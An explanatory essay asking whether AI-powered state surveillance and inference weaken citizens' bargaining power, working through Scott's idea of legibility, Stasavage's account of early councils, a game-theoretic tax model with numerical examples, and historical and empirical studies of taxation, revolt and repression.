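# Does AI-enabled state legibility remove citizens' informational bargaining power?

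## What state legibility is and why it could weaken citizens

State legibility is how much a state can reliably observe about its people and act on. For most of history it was low. Philip the Fair, king of France from 1285 to 1314, had a permanent central staff of a few dozen people, no standing military force and no way to assess for himself what a distant district could pay. To raise money, he had to negotiate with one local group after another for their consent and their help in collecting it. In a rich country today, employers and banks report wages and interest to the tax office before taxpayers fill in their returns, so officials can learn what a district earns without calling an assembly.

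Some historians and political economists think that medieval kings like Philip asked for consent partly because they did not know what their people had. If so, better information could remove a reason for asking. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this question more pressing because officials can use it to turn camera footage, satellite images, messages and payment records into knowledge about particular people, on a scale that no staff of clerks could manage and often without those people's help.

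### The terms

This sense of "legibility" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. Scott set out to explain why states always seemed hostile to people who move around, such as nomads, vagrants and runaway slaves. He came to see officials' repeated attempts to settle them as one of many ways to make a population easier to tax, conscript and keep from rebelling. He called the premodern state "partially blind" because its officials knew little about their subjects' wealth, landholdings, harvests, whereabouts or even identity. Officials learned more through permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, land surveys and population registers, which replaced customs that only local people understood with uniform records that an official in the capital could read.

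Scott illustrates legibility with beekeeping. To take honey from an old straw hive, the keeper usually had to drive off the bees and often destroyed the colony. A modern hive has standard frames, so the keeper can judge how much honey there is and lift it out. Legibility in this sense means being able both to see something and to use what one sees. For example, a police officer who notes a car's number plate can find the owner and send a fine, but usually has only a description of a passing cyclist.

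Under consent-based rule, those who govern must obtain the agreement of the governed through a council, an assembly or elections. A town has consent-based rule over its school tax, for example, if the mayor cannot raise the tax until residents have voted for it. Quiet obedience is not enough. In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), the political scientist David Stasavage notes that even autocrats need people not to revolt. He calls this tacit consent and distinguishes it from active consent, which people give or refuse in a council or assembly. He uses the term "early democracy" for premodern systems in which a ruler shared power with a council whose members did not depend on the ruler's whim. Some of these councils included most of the community and others only an elite, so the people whose consent mattered were often a small part of the population.

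Informational bargaining power is the leverage people have because the state needs their cooperation to learn something. Suppose a shopkeeper is the only witness to a robbery. The police need her account, so she can ask for protection before she talks. If a street camera recorded the robbery, the police may not need her account. She still wants protection but has less to offer in exchange.

### The argument, and where it could break

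Put together, these ideas give an argument in four steps:

1. Rulers lacked information they needed, above all about what their subjects produced.
2. People who held that information could trade it for a say in government.
3. AI gives officials the information without the people's cooperation.
4. The information therefore no longer buys a say.

In Stasavage's historical account, a ruler who underestimates what people can pay loses revenue, and one who overestimates it risks driving them to revolt or flee. Council members knew more than the ruler about local production, which gave them influence even where they had no formal right to veto a decision. Ali Ahmed and Stasavage (2020), in *Origins of Early Democracy*, tested the link between this kind of ignorance and council rule on a standard sample of human societies.

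Stasavage also describes older techniques that played a role similar to AI's. Writing let officials keep records and communicate across distances, geometry helped them survey fields, and knowledge of soils let them tax good and bad land at different rates. Rulers with these techniques could send their own subordinates to assess production, so they had less need to consult their subjects. On this reading, AI is the latest in a long series of tools that have shifted knowledge from subjects to rulers.

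Ignorance may not have been the main constraint on rulers, though. Philip was short of soldiers and tax collectors as well as facts. In the Democracy Paradox podcast interview *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (2021), Stasavage said the key reason for medieval assemblies was that central rulers had nothing resembling a bureaucratic state and "needed to go through people". A Cato Institute review of his book likewise lists collecting a tax and knowing what there is to tax as separate problems. A king who knew the yield of every field would still have needed people to collect the grain. To the extent that rulers sought consent to get that kind of help, better information alone does not remove their reason to bargain.

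Knowledge also doesn't give people a say unless they can withhold it, and a ruler who can frighten or bribe one villager into informing on another has to concede much less to get it. Elections in modern autocracies are a clearer example. In a survey of authoritarian institutions, the economists Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators hold elections to gather information, discipline officials and project strength, but not to give the population a chance to replace them. Voters in these elections give the ruler information and get no control in return. The same observation supports the first step, because it suggests that even rulers with modern police forces lack knowledge about their people and will go to some trouble to get it.

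The claim about AI rests on two abilities. AI perception is the recognition of faces, objects, speech, text or land use in raw data. AI inference is the estimation of something nobody has directly observed, such as a person's income, identity or intentions. Perception requires raw data, and inferences can be wrong. Scott's work suggests a further limit, which is that officials who rely on a simplified record miss whatever it leaves out, and a faster machine using the same record will too. In a later essay, Scott returned to the example of states that treated a forest as timber and overlooked the food, medicine and shelter that people also drew from it.

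Citizens and companies may also use AI to make themselves less legible to the state. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) sketches a future in which the United States government barely adapts to the technology. In that scenario, tax revenue falls in the early 2030s as income moves from labour to capital. AI accountants make everyone's tax affairs more convoluted, the revenue service audits a collapsing share of returns, and online discussion moves to secure channels. This forecast assumes a slow government; the same piece forecasts that some other countries will become police states and others will run capable digital administrations. The scenario adds a mechanism that is missing from the four steps. People who want to hide income can easily make their affairs more complicated, and officials then have to spend effort untangling them.

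Even if officials stop needing people's information, people may keep their say in government. Stasavage thinks this depends heavily on whether a strong bureaucracy or assemblies came first. Where the bureaucracy came first, as in China, rule by consent never really followed. Where assemblies had taken root first, as in much of western Europe, the later bureaucracy worked alongside them, which is why he ends his book fairly hopeful about the United States and western Europe. The philosopher Mathias Risse, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, applies this reasoning to AI and argues that technical advances are less likely to undermine an entrenched democracy than a country where autocracy is a real possibility. He still urges democrats to watch for autocratic tendencies at home. Modern tax offices are also a difficulty for the simplest version of the argument,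 because many of the states that know most about their citizens' incomes hold free elections, and they knew those incomes before AI.

### Knowing what people have and knowing what they may do

Scott's three tasks of the state require different facts. To levy taxes, officials need to know what people have, such as harvests, land, wages and savings. To prevent rebellion, they need to know what people may do, which means learning who meets whom and who is preparing to organise, flee or resist. Conscription requires some of both kinds of fact, since officials must find the young men and guess which of them will run.

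A ruler can know what citizens are able to pay without knowing whether they plan to revolt, or the reverse. A ruler who has surveyed every field in a province but has no informers there can set the tax exactly, but a revolt against it would still come as a surprise. If the province has informers in every tavern but has never been surveyed, the police can seize the ringleaders of a revolt, but the treasury still has to ask the villages what they can pay.

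The two kinds of knowledge weaken people in different ways. When officials learn what people have, people lose information they could have traded, but they can still threaten to leave or rise up if the ruler takes too much. They may even be safer from a ruler's blunders, because a ruler who knows their incomes is less likely to demand more than they can pay. When officials learn what people may do, people can still hide the size of their harvest, but their threats lose force because the police can arrest organisers before a crowd gathers. A ruler with both kinds of knowledge knows how much there is to take and can find the people likely to resist. A tax inspector can use a person's bank transfers to see what they earn, and a security officer can use the same transfers to see which opposition group they support.

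Much of the writing on AI and democracy moves between claims about production and claims about resistance without saying so. Stasavage's evidence about early rulers concerns production. Risse begins with production, discussing the fertility of land, then turns to the Chinese government's use of AI to watch its citizens. In *Economic Origins of Digital Dictatorship and Democracy*, Nathan Lane and Weijia Li model how technology that helps monopolists extract more from consumers spills over to the state, where it can make repression cheaper. This claim about resistance needs evidence from protests and police work, because proof that medieval kings bargained for harvest figures would not support it.

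The same is true of *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a July 2026 essay that sets out one of the broadest recent versions of the worry. It argues that watching a population used to take large numbers of informants, police officers and analysts, who could read and listen to only so much, and that AI can remove this limit. The essay cites a 2019 count by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, which found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries and facial recognition in 64. It also cites a finding by NIST, the American standards agency, that software for searching photographs of faces became about twenty times better between 2014 and 2018. These figures measure how far the tools had spread and improved, not whether the governments that bought them came to need their citizens' agreement any less.

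### What else people can withhold

Rulers have always wanted more from their subjects than information. People in large numbers can make a country ungovernable, and Earl Grey reportedly defended the British electoral reform of 1832 as a way "to prevent the necessity of revolution". People can also leave. In parts of precolonial Africa where land was plentiful, chiefs always faced the threat that their people would settle elsewhere. Workers can stop working, a threat that grew when industry gathered them into cities and large firms. Men can refuse to fight, and rulers who lacked a good way to conscript them offered them political rights. Where elections are free, citizens can vote out a government regardless of what it knows about them.

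The recent writers rely on these sources of leverage at least as much as on information. The July 2026 essay traces the unusual strength of modern citizens to industrial work, taxpaying and service in war. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, Moritz von Knebel (2026) reviews explanations for the rise and survival of democracy. He notes that elites once needed part of the population to determine the right amount of land and to carry out policy, and that they later depended on educated workers. Yet he ranks the automation of labour and rising inequality as the main dangers, with cheaper repression as a contributing factor. If machines replace enough workers and soldiers, citizens could lose much of their leverage even if the government learns nothing new about them.

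Knowledge of what people may do still affects most of the items on that list. A strike needs organisers whom the police can identify, and a family that wants to leave has to cross a border. Elections are a partial exception, because reformers made each person's vote secret. The Australian state of Victoria required a secret ballot on government-printed paper in 1856, and most Americans voted that way by 1896. Risse recounts that politicians resisted the change because they could no longer easily check whether voters they had paid had voted as agreed. A system that could infer each person's vote from purchases, messages and friendships would restore some of their ability to check.

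## How a ruler's ignorance limits what the ruler can take

The princes of early modern Europe had armies, courts and enormous prestige, yet many were close to bankruptcy. Their richer subjects pleaded poverty when a new tax came up, but some of them borrowed money at low rates and lent it to the same prince at high ones. Slantchev and Kravitz (2018), in *No Taxation Without Administration*, also find it odd that most violent resistance to taxes came from the poor, who had the least chance of winning, and that tax revolts almost disappeared over the centuries even as taxes rose a great deal.

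They attribute this pattern to princes not knowing what people had. To see whether ignorance alone could produce it, they built a game-theoretic model in which the ruler has every other advantage. The ruler sets the tax and spends the money at will. The subject can only pay or resist, and the ruler confiscates everything a defeated rebel owns.

### The most a subject will pay

The ruler demands a tax x from a subject with wealth y. Slantchev and Kravitz write U(x; y) for how well off the subject is after paying. Some tax revenue funds things that subjects value, such as defence or the enforcement of property rights, so a small tax can leave a subject better off than no tax. With no tax, the subject keeps all his wealth, so U(0; y) = y. If the ruler takes everything, the subject has nothing.

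A subject who resists wins with probability p(y), which is higher for richer people. If he wins, he keeps all his wealth and pays nothing. If he loses, he loses everything for good. On average, then, resisting is worth p(y) times y. The ruler can raise the tax until paying is worth exactly as much as resisting:

U(x; y) = p(y) · U(0; y)

A farmer has wealth of 100 and a 40% chance of winning a revolt. For simplicity, this example assumes that taxes buy him nothing he values and that crushing a revolt costs the ruler money. Resisting is worth 40 to him on average, so he will pay up to 60 in taxes. The remaining 40 is his revolt floor, the least a ruler must leave a person for obeying to be at least as good as resisting.

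In the model, the floor rises with wealth, because richer people have more to keep and a better chance of keeping it. The highest tax rises with wealth too, because Slantchev and Kravitz assume that richer people lose more on average by resisting and so will pay more to avoid a fight.

When a ruler knows each person's wealth, taxes are high and nobody revolts. The ruler can charge each person the most they will pay without revolting, and prefers this to fighting. Because subjects get some services in return for their taxes, they will pay more than the ruler could expect to seize by force.

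The ruler can take even more when the farmer also has future income at stake. The model has two rounds, which we can think of as this year and next year, and the ruler cannot make a binding promise about next year's tax. The farmer with 100 knows he will pay 60 next year whatever he does now. If he resists this year and wins, he keeps 100 now and 40 next year. If he loses, he has nothing in either year. With a 40% chance of winning, resisting is worth 56. Paying 84 now would leave him 16 this year and 40 next year, also 56. So the ruler can take 84 this year and 60 next year, because the farmer would risk two years of income by resisting.

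### Why the rich pretend to be poor

Early modern rulers rarely had accurate, current information about their subjects' wealth. The English tax known as the fifteenth began as a levy on each person's movable property, but from the 1330s each locality paid the same fixed sum, whatever happened to its economy, until the tax ended in 1624. In the eighteenth century, Dutch officials were still collecting property taxes based on seventeenth-century valuations. Elsewhere, assessors were often neighbours of the people they assessed and could be persuaded to record a low figure.

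Slantchev and Kravitz model this with a subject who is either rich or poor and a ruler who has only a belief about which is more likely. Suppose a second farmer has wealth of 60 and a 30% chance of winning a revolt. His floor is 18, so he will pay at most 42 in a single year. The ruler can't tell the two farms apart, so next year the ruler will ask for 60 only if fairly sure that the farm is the rich one, and will otherwise ask for 42.

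What the ruler learns this year therefore affects next year's tax. If the rich farmer pays a tax this year that the poor farmer would refuse, he reveals his wealth and faces a tax of 60 next year. If he revolts, as a poor farmer would, and survives, the ruler concludes that he is poor and asks for only 42. The revolt is now worth 40% of the 158 he would keep over the two years (100 this year and 58 next year), or about 63, compared with 56 when the ruler knew his wealth. To persuade him to pay, the ruler has to cut this year's tax from 84 to about 77. Slantchev and Kravitz think this helps explain why early modern tax systems gave the wealthy so many privileges.

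A rich subject may resist a tax he could easily afford. In the model, he does this more in the hope of lower taxes later than from fear of higher ones. A ruler who believes that a surviving rebel is poor will cut his tax, because a poor man would refuse the higher one. The ruler would be better off vowing never to reward a revolt, but he has no reason to keep the vow once the revolt is over, so the rich have a reason to pass as poor.

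The same reasoning shows that rich farmers must sometimes revolt. Suppose the ruler demands the full 84 this year. If rich farmers always pay, anyone who revolts must be poor, so the ruler cuts taxes for rebels, and rich farmers would do better to rebel. If rich farmers always rebel, and the ruler was confident from the start that the farmer was rich, a revolt would not change that belief or next year's tax, so the farmer would gain nothing by rebelling. In the only stable outcome, rich farmers rebel just often enough to leave the ruler unsure whether a rebel is rich or poor, and the ruler does not cut taxes for rebels. Poor farmers then revolt again next year because the ruler still demands a tax they will not pay.

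Revenue and revolts depend on how likely the ruler thinks it is that the farmer is rich. A ruler who thinks it unlikely asks for about 55 this year and 42 next year. Rich and poor farmers both pay, so the ruler learns nothing about the farmer's wealth, and a rich farmer pays about 97 over the two years instead of the 144 he would have paid a ruler who knew his wealth. A ruler who thinks it more likely may ask for 77, which the rich pay and the poor resist. A ruler who is nearly certain that the farmer is rich asks for 84 and accepts a good deal of fighting.

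As the ruler's information improves, taxes move towards the maximum and revolts become rarer, even if the ruler hires no more soldiers and provides no more services. Slantchev and Kravitz use this to explain why taxes rose over the long run while revolts declined.

The argument that a ruler's ignorance limits what the ruler can take is supported by historical cases, mostly of elites who worked hard to keep rulers from learning what they owned. The Estates of Languedoc, an assembly in southern France, met in secret, and its members swore not to reveal anything said there that might harm the assembly or its members. In Burgundy, the king's own representative complained that he did not know what the Estates were discussing. The seventeenth-century economist William Petty wanted an exact survey of land and rents, and recorded the objection that "the Sovereign would know too exactly every mans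 Estate".

Some evidence also suggests that revolts brought tax relief. Slantchev and Kravitz cite a study by Steele, Paik and Tanaka of 267 rebellions in Japan between 1603 and 1868. Taxes tended to be significantly lower after a rebellion than before it, although the ruling class had overwhelming military superiority. This fits the idea that a ruler learns something from a revolt even when it fails. But a ruler might also cut taxes simply to avoid the expense of another rebellion, and the tax figures alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

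The same difficulty arises in *Extractive Taxation and the French Revolution* (Giommoni, Loumeau and Tabellini, 2026), which found significantly more riots between 1750 and 1789 in the parts of France with heavier taxes. In the model, heavy taxes and revolts go together only while the ruler is guessing, so we would expect the French pattern under a badly informed king. But people may riot more when taxes are heavier, however much the king knows.

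### What information is worth

A simpler, one-year example lets us calculate what information is worth to the ruler. Suppose a quarter of households produce 100 and the rest produce 60, and every household will resist a tax that leaves it with less than 40. The ruler can take up to 60 from a rich household and up to 20 from a poor one. A ruler who knows which households are rich can collect an average of 30 per household.

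A ruler who cannot tell rich households from poor ones has to ask everyone for the same amount. If the demand is 20, everyone pays. If it is 60, the rich pay but the poor revolt. If each revolt costs 20 to suppress, the ruler collects an average of 15 per household and spends it all on suppression, so the best choice is to ask for 20. A more elaborate scheme, such as a menu of tax deals designed to get rich households to identify themselves, would not do better. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) restates the classical result that, when people's willingness to pay is hidden, a single take-it-or-leave-it price is the best one-off offer.

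Each rich household pays 20 when it could have paid 60. The 40 it keeps only because the ruler does not know how much it could pay is its information rent. Since a quarter of households are rich, this rent averages 10 per household across all households, which is what the ruler would gain by knowing which ones are rich. Truthful information is therefore worth up to 10 per household to the ruler. If the ruler can get it only with people's agreement, the value of consent in this example is also 10 per household, the most the ruler would give up in concessions.

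The two sides might not be able to strike a deal, because a rich household would want at least 40 for revealing its wealth and the ruler would gain only 40 from knowing it. A tax rebate therefore cannot leave both of them better off. The ruler would have to offer something that rich households value highly but that the ruler would lose little by giving, such as a say in whether to go to war or control over who collects the tax. There is more room for a deal when the ruler's ignorance causes fighting, because the two sides can then share what they would otherwise lose by fighting.

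The households also need to trust the ruler. Once a household has admitted to producing 100, the ruler can demand 60 and withdraw the concession. The English parliament tried to address this in the 1480s, when it granted Henry VII a tax to pay for 10,000 archers. Royal commissioners were to assess people's wealth, but the grant stated that this would set no precedent and that their certificates would never go to any of the king's courts of record. People resisted anyway, and the tax raised no more than £27,000 of the intended £75,000. Slantchev and Kravitz note that elites with an assembly often cared more about controlling collection than about the total sum. Local collection kept the king from seeing how much there was to tax and from continuing to collect without the elites' agreement.

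Rulers did make concessions of this kind. Garfias and Sellars (2024), in *Fiscal legibility and state development*, argue that central rulers who cannot observe local wealth often let local elites govern for them and accept the loss of control. They tested this in colonial Mexico, using the arrival of the patio process, a new way of refining silver. The process needed mercury, which the Spanish Crown supplied under a monopoly, so officials could estimate a district's silver output from its mercury use. They found that direct rule then spread faster in mining districts than elsewhere, and that over the long term the Crown invested more in measuring people's wealth there. This is better evidence than a collection of episodes, because the new technology changed what officials could see much more in some places than in others. But the people who lost bargaining power were the local elites who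 had governed for the Crown, and the finding does not show whether ordinary Mexicans ever had a say or lost one.

Now suppose that the ruler does not ask people at all but orders a survey, which could be the work of clerks or of a machine. It classifies each household correctly with probability q. The ruler demands 60 from the households flagged as rich and 20 from the others. Poor households wrongly flagged as rich revolt, pay nothing and cost 20 each to suppress. Average revenue then has four parts:

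- rich households correctly flagged, who pay 60: 15q
- poor households correctly classified, who pay 20: 15q
- rich households wrongly classified as poor, who pay 20: 5(1 − q)
- poor households wrongly flagged as rich, who revolt: −15(1 − q)

These add up to 40q − 10. The ruler could get 20 without a survey, so the survey is worth using only if q is above 0.75. At exactly 0.75, half of the flagged households are poor, because there are three times as many poor households as rich ones, and demanding 60 from them gains the ruler nothing on average over asking for 20. With 90% accuracy, revenue rises to 26, although a quarter of the flagged households are still poor and 7.5% of all households revolt.

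Although the survey is imperfect, it reduces the most the ruler would pay for truthful information from 10 to 4. A survey that is right 70% of the time would not weaken people's position, because the ruler would do better to ignore it. How accurate a survey must be to be worth using also depends on the cost of suppressing a revolt. If suppression cost the ruler nothing, a survey would be worth using from 60% accuracy, because its mistakes would do less harm.

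The equal floor of 40 simplifies the arithmetic, but in the model poorer households have lower floors. With the floors from the farmers' example, 40 for the rich and 18 for the poor, the ruler could peacefully take 42 from every household and would gain only 4.5 per household from knowing which were rich. This gain depends on how much households differ in their ability to pay, and it would be zero if all could pay the same.

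### When the floor falls

Even perfect knowledge of wealth leaves every household in the example with 40. To take more, the ruler has to lower the chance that resistance succeeds, p(y) in the model, for instance by using surveillance to learn what people might do. Slantchev and Kravitz keep that chance fixed for each level of wealth to show how far information about wealth can raise taxes without any increase in force.

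If surveillance lowers the floor from 40 to 25, the ruler can take 75 from a rich household and 35 from a poor one, and average revenue rises from 30 to 45. The table also covers the case of a ruler who can make resistance less promising but still knows nothing about individual wealth.

| What the ruler has | Demand | Rich household keeps | Poor household keeps | Revenue per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
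| No knowledge of wealth, floor of 40 | 20 from all | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Full knowledge of wealth, floor of 40 | 60 or 20 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| No knowledge of wealth, floor of 25 | 35 from all | 65 | 25 | 35 |
| Full knowledge of wealth, floor of 25 | 75 or 35 | 25 | 25 | 45 |

Learning who is rich lets the ruler take more only from rich households, because the poor were already at the floor, whereas lowering the floor hurts everyone. In this example, a lower floor also brings the ruler more money than a perfect tax register would, since a ruler with no idea who is rich collects 35 when the floor is 25. The value of truthful information stays at 10 after the floor falls. People could therefore become much poorer by losing the power to resist, even if they kept all of their informational bargaining power.

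Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, gives some evidence that governments respond to surveillance in this way. Xu argues that dictators do not know who their determined opponents are, because people hide their views to avoid punishment. Without knowing who the radicals are, a dictator can still keep moderates content with schools, pensions and other public services, so that the radicals have nobody to lead. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them is cheaper than providing for everyone. In terms of the example, these services are part of what the ruler leaves people so that they will obey.

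Xu tested the theory on about 3,000 Chinese counties, comparing those that had completed stages of the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system, with those that had not yet done so. The first stage, from before 2006, consisted mainly of population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. The second added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties received in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Where the system was in place, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu's measures have weaknesses, since security budgets also pay for ordinary police work and lists of political prisoners are incomplete. The evidence is also indirect, because Xu observed government spending and arrests rather than how people judged their chances of resisting.

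Surveillance does not always weaken citizens' bargaining power. In Nandong's model in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, a government that watches its citizens may learn from their dissent that they are unhappy. Citizens who understand this have a reason to protest together to draw its attention, and the government may end up repressing less. Surveillance can also increase one kind of resistance while reducing another. In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2022) found that in communist Poland, communities exposed to secret police officers organised more protests but committed less sabotage.

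Whichever way the floor moves, a lack of revolts is poor evidence that people agree with their government. Every row of the table describes a peaceful country, yet a rich household keeps 80 in one and 25 in another. The first country is peaceful because its ruler asks for little, and the last because its ruler knows exactly how much people will bear and has left them little prospect of resisting.

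### What the model leaves out

The model has a single subject, so it leaves out the problem of persuading neighbours to join a revolt. Real revolts depend on how many people take part, and each person may prefer to stay at home while others take the risk. A household's chance of success can therefore collapse if the police arrest one organiser, or rise quickly if a crowd gathers, even if its wealth stays the same.

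Wealth is also fixed in the model, so nobody can respond to a high tax by working less. In the worked example, a household that produces 100 keeps no more than one that produces 60 once the ruler knows everything, so it would have little reason to produce the extra 40. Slantchev and Kravitz also leave out ordinary tax evasion and the work of running a tax office. In *No Taxation without Administration*, a similarly titled article on today's developing countries, Jensen and Weigel (2026) argue that how tax administration is organised deserves attention in its own right. They note that many of these countries cannot yet rely on third-party reporting, in which employers or banks tell the state what people earn.

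Finally, Slantchev and Kravitz deliberately left representation out of their model to see what information alone could explain. Rich subjects in the model receive lower taxes for revealing their wealth, but no vote. The model explains why a ruler would make concessions in return for information, but not why the ruler would offer seats on a council when a tax break might be enough.

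## Did early rulers ask for consent because they lacked information?

Ahmed and Stasavage argue that sharing government was one way for rulers to find out how much people could pay. This could explain why a ruler would give people seats on a council and not just a tax break. People have more reason to be honest about their harvests if they have some influence over the tax that follows.

Information about what people can pay is more useful to a ruler when people differ more in their ability to pay. If Ahmed and Stasavage are right, councils should have been more common where production varied more from place to place.

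### Uneven land and councils

Ahmed and Stasavage tested this on the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 societies that anthropologists chose to represent the world's cultures with as little European influence as possible. Few of these societies left harvest records, so the test relies on estimates of how many calories the land could produce per hectare. For each society, Ahmed and Stasavage calculated how much this potential yield varied among nine squares of land, each about nine kilometres wide at the equator (*Origins of Early Democracy Appendix*). Where the variation is high, good land lies close to poor land, and an outsider would struggle to guess what any one village could pay in tax.

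About 60% of the 158 societies in the main test had a council, either in each community or at the centre. After allowing for region, location, rainfall, slope and altitude, Ahmed and Stasavage found that councils were more common where yields varied more (coefficient 0.064, standard error 0.022). Because they measured variation on a nearly logarithmic scale, this means a society with twice the variation was about four percentage points more likely to have a council, and one with ten times the variation was about 15 points more likely. The association is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. Yield variation, region and the geographic factors together explain only about a tenth of the differences in which societies had councils.

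Councils cannot have caused the variation, because they do not change how fertile the land could be. Something else could still explain both. Land with uneven yields is often hilly, for example, and people in the hills may be harder to conquer. Ahmed and Stasavage found more variation in rugged terrain, but ruggedness had little association with councils once they included yield variation. They also considered whether people formed councils to share food in bad years. The association between yield variation and councils held when they controlled for food scarcity and food sharing outside the family, although they could do this for fewer than 80 societies.

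Another check used the crops that crossed the Atlantic after 1492, such as maize and potatoes going east and wheat going west, which changed what land could grow for reasons unrelated to local politics. Councils were more common where the new crops had increased the variation in potential yields, but this association was only about half as strong and statistically weaker.

Two results count against the argument. When Ahmed and Stasavage allowed for each society's main crop, the coefficient fell only slightly, to 0.052, but it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, partly because the number of societies fell to 128. The association also varied widely by region, from strong in Mesoamerica, the Andes and the eastern Americas to slightly negative in Africa. Ahmed and Stasavage say their model predicts such differences, because a ruler's ignorance should matter only where people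 can credibly revolt or leave. But Stasavage himself cites precolonial Africa as a place where people could easily leave, so the model would predict a strong association there.

### What the councils did

Unlike a correlation across societies, historical cases can show what rulers wanted from their councils, at least where written records survive. Stasavage describes several such cases.

The case that best fits the theory is Mari, a kingdom near the present Syria-Iraq border that Hammurabi of Babylon destroyed in 1761 BCE. Its kings had to negotiate with individual towns to raise revenue, and each town's council was collectively responsible for the tax. Sometimes many townspeople gathered to say how much they could contribute. They gave the king both an estimate of what the town could pay and a commitment to pay it.

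The Huron, who lived in what is now Ontario, also governed through councils, but apparently for other reasons. In the early seventeenth century they had about twenty villages in an area roughly 56 kilometres by 32. Each village had a council, as did each of the four tribes and the whole confederacy. The village council maintained the defensive palisade, shared out food in times of need and settled disputes between clans. Chiefs had little power to make anyone obey, and a tribe could ignore a decision of the confederacy. A French missionary compared the confederacy's council to the Estates General, the national assembly of France. In this account, Huron chiefs needed consent because they had no other way to get things done, not because they were trying to find out about hidden harvests.

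In Athens, the ruling group gave poor citizens more power mainly because it needed rowers, not because it lacked information about harvests. The navy required about 15,000 people, many of them poor citizens, and in 462 BCE reformers gave the poorest citizens a greater part in the assembly. An Athenian critic of democracy admitted that this was fair, since ordinary people manned the fleet that made the city powerful.

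The cases also differ in who had a say. Anyone could attend a Huron village council and speak, according to the missionaries. Huron women chose the chiefs and could remove them, but they were not formal council members and left after lighting the council fire. Tlaxcala, a republic that resisted the Aztecs, had a council of 50 to 100 titled nobles, and Hernán Cortés described the people who worked the land as their vassals. Mari's town councils were probably elite bodies too, except when a king called a wider meeting.

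The main measure in the cross-cultural test records only whether a society had a council. It does not distinguish a village where everyone could speak from a republic of nobles, or a council that could refuse the ruler from one that could only advise. The evidence therefore suggests that rulers who knew little shared power with somebody, often the people who controlled the land. It is much weaker evidence on whether ordinary farmers gained anything from what they knew.

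### Officials instead of councils

A ruler who does not know what people produce can also appoint officials to find out. Ahmed and Stasavage tested this by looking at which societies had full-time officials unrelated to the ruler, and their results suggest that such officials could take the place of a council.

China is Stasavage's main example. According to legend, the emperor Yu the Great surveyed nine provinces and set a different tax rate for each according to its soil. Chinese officials did learn to classify soils early on, and Stasavage finds no European equivalent. He also reproduces a Chinese "fish scale" map, a land register named after its pattern of small adjoining plots. Officials used these registers to record each plot's owner and size, so that they could tax it without asking the village for an estimate.

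Governments with such officials collected far more. Stasavage estimates that the central governments of Song China in 1086 and Abbasid Iraq in 850 took more than ten times as large a share of economic output as the English and French kings did around 1300. This comparison leaves out local taxes, such as the tithes Europeans paid to the church, but Stasavage says including them would not change the conclusion.

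We would expect a gap that large if knowledge raises revenue, but the Chinese and Iraqi rulers also had more soldiers, more tax collectors and more intensive agriculture. It is also unclear whether Chinese officials ever replaced a council. The kings of the Shang dynasty, in the second millennium BCE, inherited their position under strict rules and could mobilise tens of thousands of people. On the Democracy Paradox podcast, Stasavage said that the earliest Chinese writing shows no tradition of government by council, so we do not know what came before. The clearest signs of assemblies come from a later period, when central authority was breaking down.

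Before Islam, Arabian rulers governed by consulting others. They had no bureaucracy or permanent army, and people who disliked a decision could move away. In the seventh century, Muslim armies conquered Iraq, where the Sasanian empire had recently built a bureaucracy to tax the fertile farmland. The new rulers kept the officials, and the caliphs soon governed with little consultation, despite protests. Conversely, when central bureaucracies weakened, Mesopotamian rulers turned back to local councils for help in raising revenue.

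This is good evidence that officials can replace councils, but weaker evidence that information was the reason. The caliphs acquired officials who could assess a field, collect the tax and punish anyone who refused to pay. Their territory also grew so much that tribal elders could no longer meet face to face, and nobody had worked out how to represent distant communities. AI that only estimates harvests or incomes would give a ruler one part of what the caliphs acquired.

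Later research complicates the idea that officials replace councils. *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 past states and cities, some at several dates, for a total of 40 observations. The researchers used archaeological and written evidence to score how autocratic each one was, such as whether rulers made decisions in a closed palace and whether the city had open spaces where people could gather. States whose officials held defined posts on merit tended to be less autocratic than those whose rulers gave posts to relatives and allies. Feinman and colleagues think this is because governments that depend on taxes from a broad population need competent collectors and also have to negotiate with taxpayers.

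The two studies measure different things. Ahmed and Stasavage asked whether a society had full-time officials unrelated to the ruler, while Feinman and colleagues asked how officials got their posts. Still, a skilled bureaucracy does not always come with less consent.

Feinman and colleagues also found that autocracy was much more closely linked to the source of a ruler's money than to population size. Rulers who relied more on mines, royal estates, trade routes or war booty were more autocratic, and this reliance accounted for about 54% of the variation in autocracy scores, compared with 11% for population size. The direction of cause is uncertain, because an autocrat may find it easier to seize a mine. But a ruler's ignorance gives people bargaining power only if the ruler needs what they have, so a king with a silver mine has little reason to consult farmers even if he knows nothing about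 their harvests.

### Rulers who could not keep their promises

Benati, Guerriero and Zaina (2022) argue instead, in *The Origins of Political Institutions and Property Rights*, that rulers shared power because nobody could trust their promises. In Bronze Age Mesopotamia, members of the elite controlled the courts, so farmers had nowhere to complain if the elite promised them a share of the harvest and then kept it all. Farmers who expected this had no reason to work hard.

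In the model, the elite owns the harvest, and farming takes effort that nobody can see. The elite cannot credibly promise the farmers grain, but it can spend part of the harvest on things that benefit them, such as an army whose soldiers receive food and a share of the booty. It can also let the farmers decide how much to spend and on what, so they do not have to trust its promises.

Suppose farmers need a return worth at least 30 to them to make the effort of farming worthwhile, and the expected harvest is 50. They value each unit of spending at 0.75 if they choose what it goes on, and at 0.5 if the elite chooses. If the elite controlled spending, even spending the whole harvest would be worth only 25 to the farmers, so they would not farm. If the farmers controlled it, they would farm and spend all 50, which would be worth 37.5 to them. The elite values spending chosen by the farmers at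 0.5 per unit, so it would get 25, which is better than having no harvest.

Now suppose the expected harvest is 100. The elite can stay in charge, spend 60 on things worth 30 to the farmers, and keep the other 40. In this model, the elite share power when harvests are poor and can avoid doing so when harvests are good. Their choice doesn't depend on how well they can observe farming.

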